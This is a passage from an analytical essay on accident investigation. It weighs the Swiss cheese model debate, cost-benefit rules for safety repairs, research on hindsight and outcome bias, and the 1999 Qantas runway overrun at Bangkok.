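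The programmes differ most when nobody knows what the next threat is. A guard who can recognise a speeding train and stop it is useful whether the driver has collapsed, fallen asleep or misread a sign, while a better pedal helps in fewer cases. That is a good argument for spending money on recovery, but no organisation can train everyone for everything, so managers who accept the argument still have to rank capacities. Like Reason, proponents of Safety-II need evidence that organisations which do more of what they recommend have fewer accidents than similar organisations which do less.

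### Hopkins's answer to Dekker

Hopkins quotes Dekker as arguing against accident investigation on the grounds that the past does not fully determine the future, which puts the usefulness and validity of retrospective analysis in doubt. Hopkins replies that this confuses sufficient causes with necessary ones. Looking for sufficient causes would be a waste of time, because an investigator could never know all the relevant factors or rely on them to stay the same. But investigators who use the Swiss cheese model look for necessary causes, which they can establish without being able to predict anything.

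Dekker also presents the model as a product of the world view of Descartes and Newton. He takes Newton's third law to imply that every effect has an equal cause, so the small oddities of ordinary work could not explain a disaster. Hopkins objects that the law concerns forces. Under the law, a trigger pushes back on the finger that pulls it, but the pull can still cause a death. Dekker associates the model with treating human error as a final explanation. Hopkins points out that its users look for the reasons behind an error, such as poor lighting on a dial that somebody misread.

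Hopkins's argument is stronger than Dekker's. Uncertainty about the future is no reason to stop learning from the past, and the digression about Newton doesn't support Dekker's case. But Hopkins responded only to what Dekker wrote about the Swiss cheese model. He didn't answer Cook's more practical objection that knowing the necessary causes of the last accident may be of little use if the next one will come from a different set of flaws. Logic can't settle that, because it depends on how much of the total risk involves the flaw in question.

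Hopkins also answers the criticism that investigators are wise only after the event. He accepts that hindsight is dangerous when assigning blame, but calls it "a virtue, not a vice" when trying to prevent the next accident. This seems right for finding flaws, since the Waterfall investigators learned a good deal about the pedal, and State Rail could have used that information earlier. It is less clear that hindsight helps in deciding how much to spend on a flaw, because someone who has just seen an accident may overestimate the chance of another.

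The dispute has more than two sides. Hopkins accuses Leveson of mistaking the Swiss cheese model for a row of dominoes, but Leveson also rejects Safety-II. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) offers a separate approach based on systems theory, which she says has greatly reduced accident rates in aviation and other industries.

### When is a repair worth its cost?

All these positions leave a manager with more possible improvements than money. A simple rule shows how much she has to predict in order to choose. She should make a repair when

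cost of the repair < p × s × L

where p is the probability of an accident over the life of the repair if she does nothing, s is the share of that probability which the repair removes, and L is the loss if the accident happens, including whatever value she puts on lives.

In the invented industry of 1,000 plants described earlier, the risk of an accident was 7.5% at plants with a disconnected alarm and about 0.2% at the others. If an accident costs $100 million and an automatic shut-off system would halve the risk at any plant, the system is worth about $3.7 million at a plant with a disconnected alarm and about $110,000 at any other.

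| Cost of the shut-off system per plant | Plants with a disconnected alarm | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Install | Install |
| $1 million | Install | Do not install |
| $10 million | Do not install | Do not install |

If the system costs $50,000 per plant, the regulator should require it everywhere, and if it costs $10 million, no plant should have it. Knowing which plants have a disconnected alarm doesn't change either decision, but it matters a great deal if the system costs $1 million. Installing it at all 1,000 plants would then cost $1 billion and prevent about five accidents, a net loss of $500 million. Installing it only at the 107 plants with a disconnected alarm would cost $107 million and prevent about four, a net gain of $293 million, even though a disconnected alarm is far too weak a sign to predict which plants will have accidents.

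So a weak predictor is good enough when the repair costs less than it is worth at plants with the warning sign but more than it is worth at plants without it. That range is wide for the disconnected alarm. But out-of-date procedures would raise the value of the shut-off system only from $500,000 at an average plant to about $550,000, so finding them would hardly ever change the decision.

Likelihood ratios help estimate the inequality's p, and Hopkins's necessary causes help estimate its s. A flaw can help with one estimate but not the other. If disconnected alarms are only a symptom of careless management, they are a good guide to where accidents will happen, but reconnecting them will prevent few. The pedal was no help in telling which Tangara would crash, but replacing it would have removed much of the danger from a driver's collapse. In this sense, Hopkins is right to separate prevention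 from prediction.

The manager doesn't need exact figures either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that vigilance controls for all Tangaras would have cost $10 million and removed 90% of the risk from a driver's collapse, and that a crash would have cost $100 million. The controls would have been worth buying if the chance of such a crash over the remaining life of the trains was above 11%. If the trains had thirty years left, that is about 0.4% a year, or one crash in roughly 260 years. State Rail's steering committee would have had to judge whether the true chance was higher or lower than that. The committee disagreed with Anderson, the expert who recommended a vigilance control, about one measurable part of that chance, whether the pedal would stay down.

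Drastic measures require much better prediction. If closing a plant cost $50 million and removed all the risk of a $100 million accident, closing it would make sense only if an accident were more likely than not. A disconnected alarm doesn't make an accident nearly that likely. So a regulator who can prevent an accident only by shutting down the plant does need something close to a forecast.

The rule also makes Reason's fitness argument more exact. When a repair affects several kinds of accident, the manager should add up p × s × L across them. Suppose a company faces thirty kinds of accident, each with a probability of 1% and a loss of $100 million. Fixing a flaw that accounts for 90% of the risk of one kind is worth $900,000. Better maintenance planning that removes 10% of the risk of every kind is worth $3 million, although it would probably not have prevented any particular accident.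 If it removes only 1%, it is worth $300,000. The case for general fitness therefore depends on s, which is the hardest of the three numbers to measure. A few volunteers in a simulator can show whether a pedal stays down, but no comparable test exists for maintenance planning.

When the budget can't cover every repair that passes the rule, the manager should start with those that prevent the most expected loss per dollar. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a repair that looks 200 times as good as another is still better, but one that looks twice as good may well be worse. A cheap repair may also come before one that fixes a greater danger. Moving a misplaced speed board, for example, costs so little that it could reasonably come before replacing the pedals on a whole fleet, even though the pedals are far more dangerous.

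## How much does knowing the outcome change what seems foreseeable?

Anyone who judges State Rail's choices today knows that the train overturned. To apply the repair rule fairly to its steering committee, they would have to estimate the probability of a crash using only what the committee knew in the 1990s. For about fifty years, psychologists have tested how well people can do this, and they distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. People can show outcome bias even when they know exactly how large the risk was.

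### A war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the first direct tests of hindsight bias. Fischhoff randomly assigned students to five groups, and all of them read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told the outcome and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For each of the other four groups, the passage included an extra sentence that presented a different one of those outcomes as true, so three of these groups received a false ending.

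Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among students who did not know the ending. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and with three other stories, about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more likely than students who had not. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Learning of an outcome about doubled the odds students gave it.

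The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won, 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 among those who were given no ending. This matters for latent conditions because anyone who lists the organisational factors behind an accident is judging which facts are relevant. If a driver had overturned a Tangara because of a misplaced speed board, the speed boards would now look like the obvious warning, and few people would care about the letters on the pedal.

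Fischhoff then tested whether people could undo the effect. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and 94 others to guess how students elsewhere had answered without knowing it. The first group still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points too high, and the second group 8.7 points too high. The instructions reduced the original effect by less than a fifth, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

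### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Hindsight bias has three parts. People misremember their own forecasts, come to see the outcome as inevitable, and come to believe that they or others could have foreseen it.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied memory in 1972 by asking people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they really were for events they believed had happened, and as lower for events they believed had not. Fischhoff's first experiment with the Gurkhas is closer to a test of inevitability, although only about 2% of the students who knew an ending gave it a probability of 100%. The experiments in which students tried to ignore the ending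 are closer to tests of foreseeability.

Later researchers have measured separately how inevitable and how foreseeable an outcome seems. The Association for Psychological Science's *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say ‘I Saw It Coming’* describes a study in which Julia Groß, Hartmut Blank and Ute Bayen asked 75 students to imagine themselves in 16 situations. The students rated each outcome on both measures before and after they learned it, then tried to recall their first ratings. In a passage quoted by Thrive Global, the researchers argued that people who think they could have foreseen a bad event may blame themselves but may also look for ways to do better, whereas people who think it was inevitable have no reason to try.

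For latent conditions, foreseeability matters most. Whether State Rail could have recognised the danger of the pedal depends on what people could have known, so anyone who overestimates how foreseeable the danger was will also overestimate how well latent conditions can be identified in advance. The inevitability part mainly affects how much managers spend afterwards on preventing a repeat. Memory matters when investigators interview witnesses who say they had always been worried, but it can't affect a written record such as the instructor's 1988 letter.

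The bias also affects ranking and forecasting much more than finding, because ranking and forecasting depend on judgements of relevance and probability. Finding is fairly safe from it, since investigators who measure the force holding a pedal down will get the same result whether or not they know about a crash.

### A flood before and after it happened

American courts often judge negligence by Judge Learned Hand's formula, which is the same as the repair rule for a precaution that removes all of the risk. Under this formula, a defendant was careless if they left out a precaution that the rule justified. The law requires jurors to use the probability of an accident as it looked beforehand, although they always hear the case after the accident has happened.

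Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can set aside a known outcome when judging what was foreseeable. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour tape with slides about a city with a new drawbridge over a river that normally froze in winter. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty all winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river underneath it. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

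Some students heard the evidence at a meeting of the city's planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had not hired anyone, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery had sued. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Of the 25 students at the planning meeting, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator, while 29 of the 51 at the trial (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

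The probability estimates moved much less than the verdicts. The averages Kamin and Rachlinski report for each group imply a mean estimate of about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. Because the 10% threshold lay between them, a four-point shift was enough to change many decisions. A similar shift would have changed very few if the operator had cost $10,000 or $500,000. So hindsight bias changes the most decisions when the arguments for and against a precaution were nearly balanced.

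The evidence on the tape seems to favour the planners. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge. If a jam could cause a flood only in a year of high water, the chance of such a flood was at most about 8% a year.

The trial also differed from the meeting in other ways. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial directs attention to blame, and that they did not tell the jurors that the bakery had the burden of proof. Some jurors may have decided on a verdict first and then picked a probability to match it. These pressures make it harder to say what caused the difference, but the difference is no less important, because a real defendant faces them too.

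### The same decision with a better or worse result

The jurors could disagree about how likely the flood had been, so to isolate outcome bias, researchers have to tell people the probability. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical cases, most of them in pairs that differed only in whether the treatment succeeded. In one, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

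The students rated the physician's decision to operate on the heart patient 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, partly because many remembered their earlier answer.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided that problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. The decision scored 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The size of such a gap is often given as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Here d was 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. These are large effects, though they come from a single story. The average rating after a death was still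 on the positive side of the scale, so participants on average did not think the decision was wrong.

Most participants thought they should take the outcome into account, and their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they also rated decisions that turned out well more highly (d = 0.64, 95% CI 0.21 to 1.08). Many participants may therefore disagree with decision theorists about what makes a decision good, rather than be making a mistake they would correct if someone pointed it out.

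Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version with identical care but with a temporary injury made permanent, or the reverse. According to an official summary of the study, the anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the outcome was severe. Caplan and colleagues did not tell the reviewers how likely each injury was, so the result may reflect hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. People today would presumably judge the steering committee that turned down a vigilance control for the Tangaras less harshly if no driver had ever collapsed.

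### How large and how reliable is hindsight bias?

Two reviews have pooled many experiments on hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. *A meta-analysis of research on hindsight bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome made no difference.

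Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect among 890 people (d = 0.60). They also repeated a 1977 experiment on how surprising scientific results seem to people who already know them, and again found the bias, this time among 608 people (d = 0.40). But Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. When they pooled all their comparisons in an analysis they had not planned, d was only 0.12. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failure, by Pinto (2024), in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The entry's wording is nearly identical to that of Seda and colleagues, so the two may well describe the same data.

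The Brazilian result is a reason to doubt that the effect has a fixed size, though it is not enough to overturn decades of positive results. Fischhoff's own results also varied. In his second experiment, students who were told of a British victory and tried to ignore it put its probability at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among students who were not told the outcome. Students who tried to ignore a Gurkha victory did show some bias. We therefore can't correct an investigator's estimate by subtracting a standard ten points.

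### When the outcome is evidence

An accident can teach people something about the risk, so those who change their minds afterward are not necessarily biased. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. We learn something about the rest of the deck from each card if we don't know how many are red, but we learn nothing if we know it's an ordinary deck and put each card back. The readers of the heart case knew that the operation kills 8% of patients, so one more death was no evidence about the risk. State Rail had no such figure for trains whose drivers collapse, so it could reasonably have raised its estimate after Waterfall.

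A higher estimate of flood risk after a flood can reflect learning rather than bias. Suppose that the planners' evidence about the drawbridge was equivalent to a record of 2 floods in 22 years, or 9% a year. Another winter with a flood would make the record 3 in 23, or 13%. The students' average estimates before and after the flood were also 9% and 13%.

| Question | Right estimate | Verdict at a threshold of 10% |
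|---|---|---|
| Should the city hire an operator for next winter? | 13% | Yes |
| Should it have hired one for last winter? | 9% | No |

A juror who says 13% has therefore learned from the outcome and is right about the risk next winter, but if she uses that figure to judge what the city should have known last winter, the extra four points are bias. This also qualifies Hopkins's view that hindsight is a virtue in prevention. An investigator can use the higher estimate to recommend repairs, but not to claim that managers could have ranked the flaw correctly before the accident.

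The more people already knew, the less an accident should change their estimate. If the planners' evidence had been equivalent to 20 floods in 220 years, the new flood would have raised the estimate only from 9.1% to 9.5%, and the city would still have had no reason to hire an operator. Major accidents are rare and their probabilities are usually very uncertain, so a single accident can justify a large revision.

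A further defence of hindsight is that learning an outcome can justify a higher estimate of how likely other people would have thought it. Suppose one of Fischhoff's students had to guess what probability people who didn't know the result would have given a British victory, and thought 10% and 40% equally likely answers. Before she learned the result, her best guess would be 25%. If people's estimates are generally accurate, a British victory is four times as likely in the second case as in the first, so learning that the British won should make her lean towards 40% and raise her best guess to 34%. That nine-point rise is about as large as the one Fischhoff found.

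This argument works only if she is very unsure what others would have said. If she were torn between 20% and 30%, her guess should rise by just one point. Fischhoff's students read the same passage as the people whose answers they were guessing, so they probably weren't unsure enough to justify the full nine points. The argument also can't explain Baron and Hershey's results, because everyone in their study knew the odds. It is stronger for Caplan and colleagues' study, where a reviewer might have suspected that a permanent injury was a sign of carelessness that the summary left out. In general, outsiders can infer more from an accident about what managers knew when they have little other evidence, so the crash adds little once investigators have State Rail's letters and minutes.

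Hindsight bias may be partly a side effect of acquiring useful knowledge, because people who have updated their beliefs find it hard to recover their old ones. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that people who learned some true values in a field misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they were, even for objects whose values they had not been told. The same people also made better estimates for new objects.

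Fischhoff thought the bias was seriously harmful because people who never find the past surprising have little reason to revise the rules they use to predict the future. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect. Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, wrote that psychologists had long supposed that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgements, but he knew of no study that had shown this.

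### What reduces the effect?

Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier experiments on reducing hindsight bias. It did not help to warn people about the bias, urge them to try harder, make the task more personally relevant or pay them for unbiased answers. Some researchers had more success by asking people to consider other outcomes or by substantially restructuring the task, but no technique removed the bias completely.

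Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether advice could reduce hindsight bias in mock jurors. The judge reminded about half of them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that the flood had never happened. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no such advice. The advice did not eliminate the bias, but with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points.

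The successful experiments may have worked because they required more effort from participants. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, participants in those studies had to give reasons why something else could have happened, or list facts that supported other outcomes, while the jurors only had to imagine alternatives. A reviewer of the Waterfall crash could do the same by writing down how the driver's collapse at the controls might have ended harmlessly. The driver's foot might have slipped off the pedal, the guard might have pulled his brake, or the line ahead might have been straight.

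But asking people to think of alternative outcomes can backfire. Roese (2004) explained in *Twisted pair* that people who find it hard to think of alternatives may become more convinced that the actual outcome was bound to happen. Asking for two or three alternatives is presumably safer than asking for ten.

There is less research on remedies for outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Sezer and others reduced the bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking them to rate the decisions. This may not help much when people disagree about whether outcomes should count at all.

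The surest way to avoid both biases is to keep the outcome from the people judging the decision. Two legal scholars, Wexler and Schopp, proposed splitting trials so that jurors would decide whether a defendant had been careless before learning what had happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to eliminate hindsight bias, but they doubted that jurors could be kept from realising there had been an accident. The same problem arises in an inquiry into a train crash, because the investigators already know there was a crash.

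People can also write down their estimates before anything happens. Fischhoff and Beyth could measure how far people misremembered their Nixon forecasts only because they had kept the originals. The warnings quoted in the Waterfall report included no probabilities, so nobody can tell from them how likely State Rail's managers thought a crash was.

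## How does hindsight enter accident investigations, and what corrects it?

Knowing how an accident ended can affect which records investigators read, how they trace causes, where they stop tracing them and what they think people should have done. A 1999 runway overrun at Bangkok is a good case for examining these effects, because critics later disputed the findings and the investigators' figures help settle the dispute.

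### The overrun at Bangkok

On the night of 23 September 1999, a Qantas Boeing 747-400 from Sydney landed at Bangkok during a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway. None of the 410 people on board reported a serious injury. Thailand delegated the investigation to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

According to ATSB's *Boeing 747-438, VH-OJH, Bangkok, Thailand, 23 September 1999* (2001), the first officer was flying when the aircraft entered very heavy rain about 200 feet above the ground. It crossed the start of the runway 15 knots too fast and 32 feet too high. At about 10 feet, the captain told the first officer to go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but three seconds later the wheels touched down, 1,002 m along the 3,150 m runway. The rain eased at that moment, and the captain could see the far end of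 the runway. He pulled the levers back without saying anything.

One of the four levers stayed forward slightly longer than the others, which switched off the automatic brakes. The first officer was unsure who was in control and whether they were landing. Nobody selected reverse thrust, which uses the engines to slow the aircraft. The tyres were aquaplaning (riding up on the water), so the brakes were about a third as effective as on a dry runway.

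The ATSB listed six active failures, including the cancelled go-around. It also found two inadequate defences: Qantas's procedures and training for landing on wet runways, and its training in choosing a landing configuration. Since December 1996 Qantas had preferred pilots to land with flaps 25 instead of flaps 30 and to use only idle reverse thrust. This saved money, for example on brakes and noise charges, but the lower flap setting meant landing faster. Pilots were supposed to use flaps 30 on a "contaminated" runway, but no manual defined the term. Many thought it meant snow, ice or 13 mm of water, although 3 mm is enough for aquaplaning. The investigators traced these gaps to five organisational weaknesses, such as the lack of any formal way to assess the risks of a new procedure.

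### Where knowledge of the outcome acts

Investigators can't read everything, so they start with records that seem related to what went wrong. The ATSB sent Qantas's 747-400 pilots 42 questions on issues associated with the accident, and 240 pilots replied. When asked about occurrences that had made them uncomfortable, they mostly described approaches and landings. The investigators attributed this to the focus of the other questions. If the aircraft had caught fire at the gate, a survey about the fire would probably have produced stories about refuelling, and the same airline would have appeared to have different weaknesses.

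Tracing causes backwards has a similar effect. The crew did not use reverse thrust, partly because they didn't know how much it mattered on a wet runway. They didn't know because Qantas had not trained them, having overlooked the need for training when it changed the procedure in 1996. Told in this order, each step seems to lead to the overrun. But Qantas crews had used the new procedure for almost three years before the accident, and a search of the ATSB's database found no earlier report of trouble related to it.

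The accident model in an investigator's manual also influences what the investigator looks for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight such manuals and summarised the result as "what you look for is what you find". In its Bangkok investigation, the ATSB used a version of Reason's model with four headings: active failures, local factors, inadequate defences and organisational factors. Investigators with four headings to fill will probably find something for each. The ATSB acknowledged that anyone who investigates an organisation in detail is likely to find deficiencies, which is almost exactly Young and colleagues' complaint.

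A chain of causes has no natural end, so investigators need a rule for when to stop. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that they tend to stop at a familiar cause they know how to fix. The Bangkok investigators stopped at Qantas's management and at the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), Australia's aviation regulator, both of which could change their practices. Stopping there is sensible for prevention and resembles Hopkins's rule of concentrating on causes that somebody can control. But it means the last cause in a report is not necessarily the deepest or most important.

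Hindsight can also enter through statements about what people should have done. The ATSB wrote that the crew should ideally have concluded from the weather and the type of runway that braking might be less than good. But a controller had just told them that the crew of an aircraft that landed about six minutes before them had reported braking as "good". Much of the evidence that braking was poor comes from recordings of the accident landing. The ATSB added that it was unreasonable to expect a crew with so little training on the subject to reach this conclusion, so its "should have" describes what better training might have achieved and is not a judgement of the crew. Without that addition, the statement would have been a clear case of hindsight bias.

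### Did the latent conditions matter?

Young and colleagues argue that the investigators forced the accident into Reason's model. John Faulkner, a co-author, had been manager of flight safety at Qantas, so he had inside knowledge but possibly also a stake in the matter. They think the decisive event was the captain's cancellation of the go-around, an "irrational" act that went against his training and may have been partly due to panic. If so, they write, none of the latent failures are relevant, and the investigators should have concentrated on why he cancelled it.

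The ATSB explained that the touchdown and the sudden improvement in visibility had removed the captain's reasons for going around, and that he had often overridden other pilots' actions when training them. The investigators called his decision "considered but rapid". That description rests on his own account and a reaction time of about a second and a half, so it is weak evidence against panic. He had also been awake for almost 21 hours, but the investigators could not establish that fatigue affected his actions.

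The investigators' estimates of landing distance are better evidence of whether the procedure mattered. The runway was 3,150 m long, and all the figures below assume poor braking.

| Landing | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Flaps 25, idle reverse (Qantas's preferred procedure) | 3,320 m |
| Flaps 30, idle reverse | 2,994 m |
| Flaps 25, full reverse | 2,572 m |
| Flaps 30, full reverse | 2,419 m |
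| Flaps 25, no reverse, late touchdown and late braking (as in the accident) | 5,247 m |

The first four rows assume a touchdown at the ideal point. The last row is theoretical, because soft ground stopped the aircraft much sooner. The investigators warned that the figures are approximate, partly because nobody knows how deep the water was.

The first row is the strongest evidence for the ATSB's position. A crew that touched down perfectly, never considered a go-around and followed the company's preferred procedure would still have needed 170 m more runway than there was. So Young and colleagues go too far when they write that the captain's single act "precipitated the whole event".

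But the same estimates show that the cancelled go-around mattered a great deal. According to the ATSB, the late touchdown added 636 m to the landing, and a seven-second delay before the aircraft began to slow down added 546 m. Adding both to the shortest distance in the table gives about 3,600 m, which is still an overrun. Adding only the late touchdown gives about 3,055 m, and the aircraft would just have stopped in time. These sums are rough, since the investigators calculated the delay's effect for a landing without reverse thrust, but they suggest that flaps 30 and full reverse would have prevented the overrun only if they had also led to an earlier touchdown or less confusion. The investigators thought flaps 30 would have made a long landing much less likely. Their conclusion that flaps 30 and full reverse would "most probably" have prevented the overrun therefore depends on how the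 first officer would have flown as well as on stopping distances.

If the captain had let the go-around continue, the aircraft would very probably have climbed away safely. Cancelling it was therefore a necessary cause in Hopkins's sense. The procedure probably was too, so the captain's act doesn't make the latent conditions irrelevant.

Young and colleagues also find it hard to see how the latent conditions could have influenced the captain's decision. The report contains a possible answer. He cancelled the go-around because he judged that he had enough runway left to stop, and the ATSB noted that this would have been true on a dry or ordinarily wet runway. He was wrong because the aircraft aquaplaned, a danger Qantas had not taught its pilots to assess. A captain with better training might have let the go-around continue. The investigators did not make this argument when they discussed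 the cancellation, and it's uncertain whether he would have recalled any training in so short a time.

The finding about the procedure was probably more valuable for prevention. Pilots rarely cancel a go-around after touchdown, but they routinely land on wet runways. The ATSB cites a count of 111 landing overruns by Western-built jet airliners between 1970 and early 1998. At least 78 happened on water-affected runways, and in 36 of those the touchdown appeared to have been normal. Better procedures could help prevent such accidents even when nobody makes a mistake like the captain's. The journalist Paul Phelan reported that Qantas overhauled its crew training and doubled the size of its safety department.

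### The bureau's later framework

The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) set out stricter rules for reaching findings. The bureau thought that many investigators around the world relied mainly on experience and intuition, and did much of their analysis while writing the report. Under the new framework, investigators use the accident model only to identify possible factors. They then have to test whether each one existed, whether it influenced the accident and whether it was important for other reasons.

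The Bangkok case can illustrate the tests. Anyone could establish that a gap in the manuals existed by reading them, since they gave no landing distances for conditions worse than "wet". The test for influence is a but-for test. A factor contributed if, without it, one of three things would probably have been true:

- The accident would not have happened.
- Its consequences would have been less serious.
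- Another contributing factor would not have existed.

"Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%. The third option lets investigators work back one link at a time, without having to show that the accident would probably not have happened without a remote factor. Suppose a bad roster tired a ship's officer, his tiredness caused a mistake, and the mistake put the ship aground. If each link is 70% likely and there is no other route from the roster to the grounding, the chance that a better roster would have prevented the grounding is only about 34%. The roster would still count as a contributing factor, because each link is above the 66% threshold.

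The ATSB accepts that a factor's connection to the accident weakens with distance. It chose the rule because investigators who had to prove a near-certain connection rarely listed organisational problems. That is a good reason if the aim is to find more flaws, but a reader who sees a remote factor listed as "contributing" may overestimate its effect.

The percentage is also less exact than it looks. After a fatal crash near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005, CASA argued at the inquest that 66% was too low. The state coroner praised the attempt at a scientific approach but doubted that anyone could measure judgements about human behaviour so precisely. Hindsight can also bias the estimates that investigators compare with the threshold, and the threshold can't correct that bias. Like Fischhoff's students, an investigator who knows the outcome could judge a link 70% likely when it would have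 seemed 50% likely before the accident.

The framework is more helpful where it separates a factor's contribution to the accident from its danger in the future. A "safety issue" is a weakness in an organisation or system that could reduce safety in future, whether or not it contributed to the accident. This is close to Reason's idea of a latent condition. The ATSB uses Bangkok as its example:

| | Contributed to the overrun | Did not contribute |
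|---|---|---|
| Safety issue | Qantas's risk assessment; its procedures and training for wet runways | Ungrooved runway; cabin crew's procedures and training for passing on information in an emergency |
| Not a safety issue | Several actions by the flight crew; heavy rain | Captain's probable moderate fatigue |

Investigators grade safety issues as critical, significant or minor according to the future risk they pose. Important factors that did not contribute to the accident go under a separate heading in the report, and the ATSB says these can matter more than the factors that did. Reporting them separately largely resolves the complaint by Young and colleagues that the term "latent failure" implies a contribution to the accident. It also avoids treating a flaw as harmless just because it did not contribute to this accident.

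The accident still determines where investigators look. The ATSB advises them not to stray too far from the "paths of contribution", since they don't have the resources to audit a whole organisation. At Bangkok, the nose landing gear collapsed into the fuselage and disabled both the normal and the backup systems for speaking to the cabin. The investigators then found that parts of both systems were in the same vulnerable place. An engineer could have seen this from the aircraft's drawings before any accident. But an equally serious flaw unrelated to landing would probably not have appeared in the report. The flaws in accident reports are therefore not a representative sample of an organisation's flaws, even when the reports include some that did not contribute to the accident.

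### Working forward in time

Young and colleagues, citing Dekker, suggest that investigators start with the circumstances and work forward to the accident. The ATSB did something like this in its account of the flight, which is chronological and distinguishes what the recorders captured from what the crew said they had been thinking.

About twenty minutes before landing, the crew chose stronger automatic braking "for the water", and the captain described the rain as "just a shower". Six minutes before touchdown, a weather observation put visibility at 1,500 m, but nobody told the crew. Three minutes before touchdown, another Qantas 747 abandoned its landing because of the rain. The crew did not hear about it because they had not yet switched to the tower's radio frequency. A report of good braking followed. The decision to continue looks much more reasonable to someone who follows the events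 in this order than to someone who starts with the aircraft in the mud.

The same exercise gives more reason to criticize Qantas's managers. When they changed the procedure, they knew that flaps 25 was a certified setting and that some other major airlines had similar procedures. But Boeing's advisory tables, which Qantas left out of its manuals, indicated that a flaps 25 landing with only idle reverse would need more runway than Bangkok had if braking was poor. Qantas's airport notes also warned that Bangkok's runways were slippery when wet, a warning they gave for no other airport its 747s regularly used. Someone who read the tables and notes together before the accident could have found the flaw and had good reason to rank it highly, but could not have learned from them when an overrun would happen.

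Working forward through the events reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it. Investigators still know how the flight ended when they choose what to put in the timeline, and the people they interview know it too. Researchers could measure how much the method helps by giving two groups of investigators the same file with different endings, an overrun or an uneventful landing, and asking half of each group to work forward and half to work backward. If the method works, the deficiencies listed for the two endings should be more alike among investigators who worked forward than among those who worked backward.

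### Comparing with ordinary flights

Investigators can also check whether what they found was unusual. In the ATSB's survey, 84% of pilots said they had rarely or never used full reverse thrust in the year before the accident, and 91% disagreed that their training had given them adequate exposure to contaminated runways. The Bangkok crew were therefore fairly typical. This is a reason to blame the training more than the individuals, but it also means the training had a likelihood ratio of about 1 within its own fleet, as the Waterfall pedal did.

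The ATSB compared Qantas's procedures with those of six other major 747-400 operators and found that the others gave crews fuller information about wet runways, had more cautious procedures, or both. So not every airline shared this weakness, but the comparison doesn't show whether it made Qantas more likely to have an overrun.

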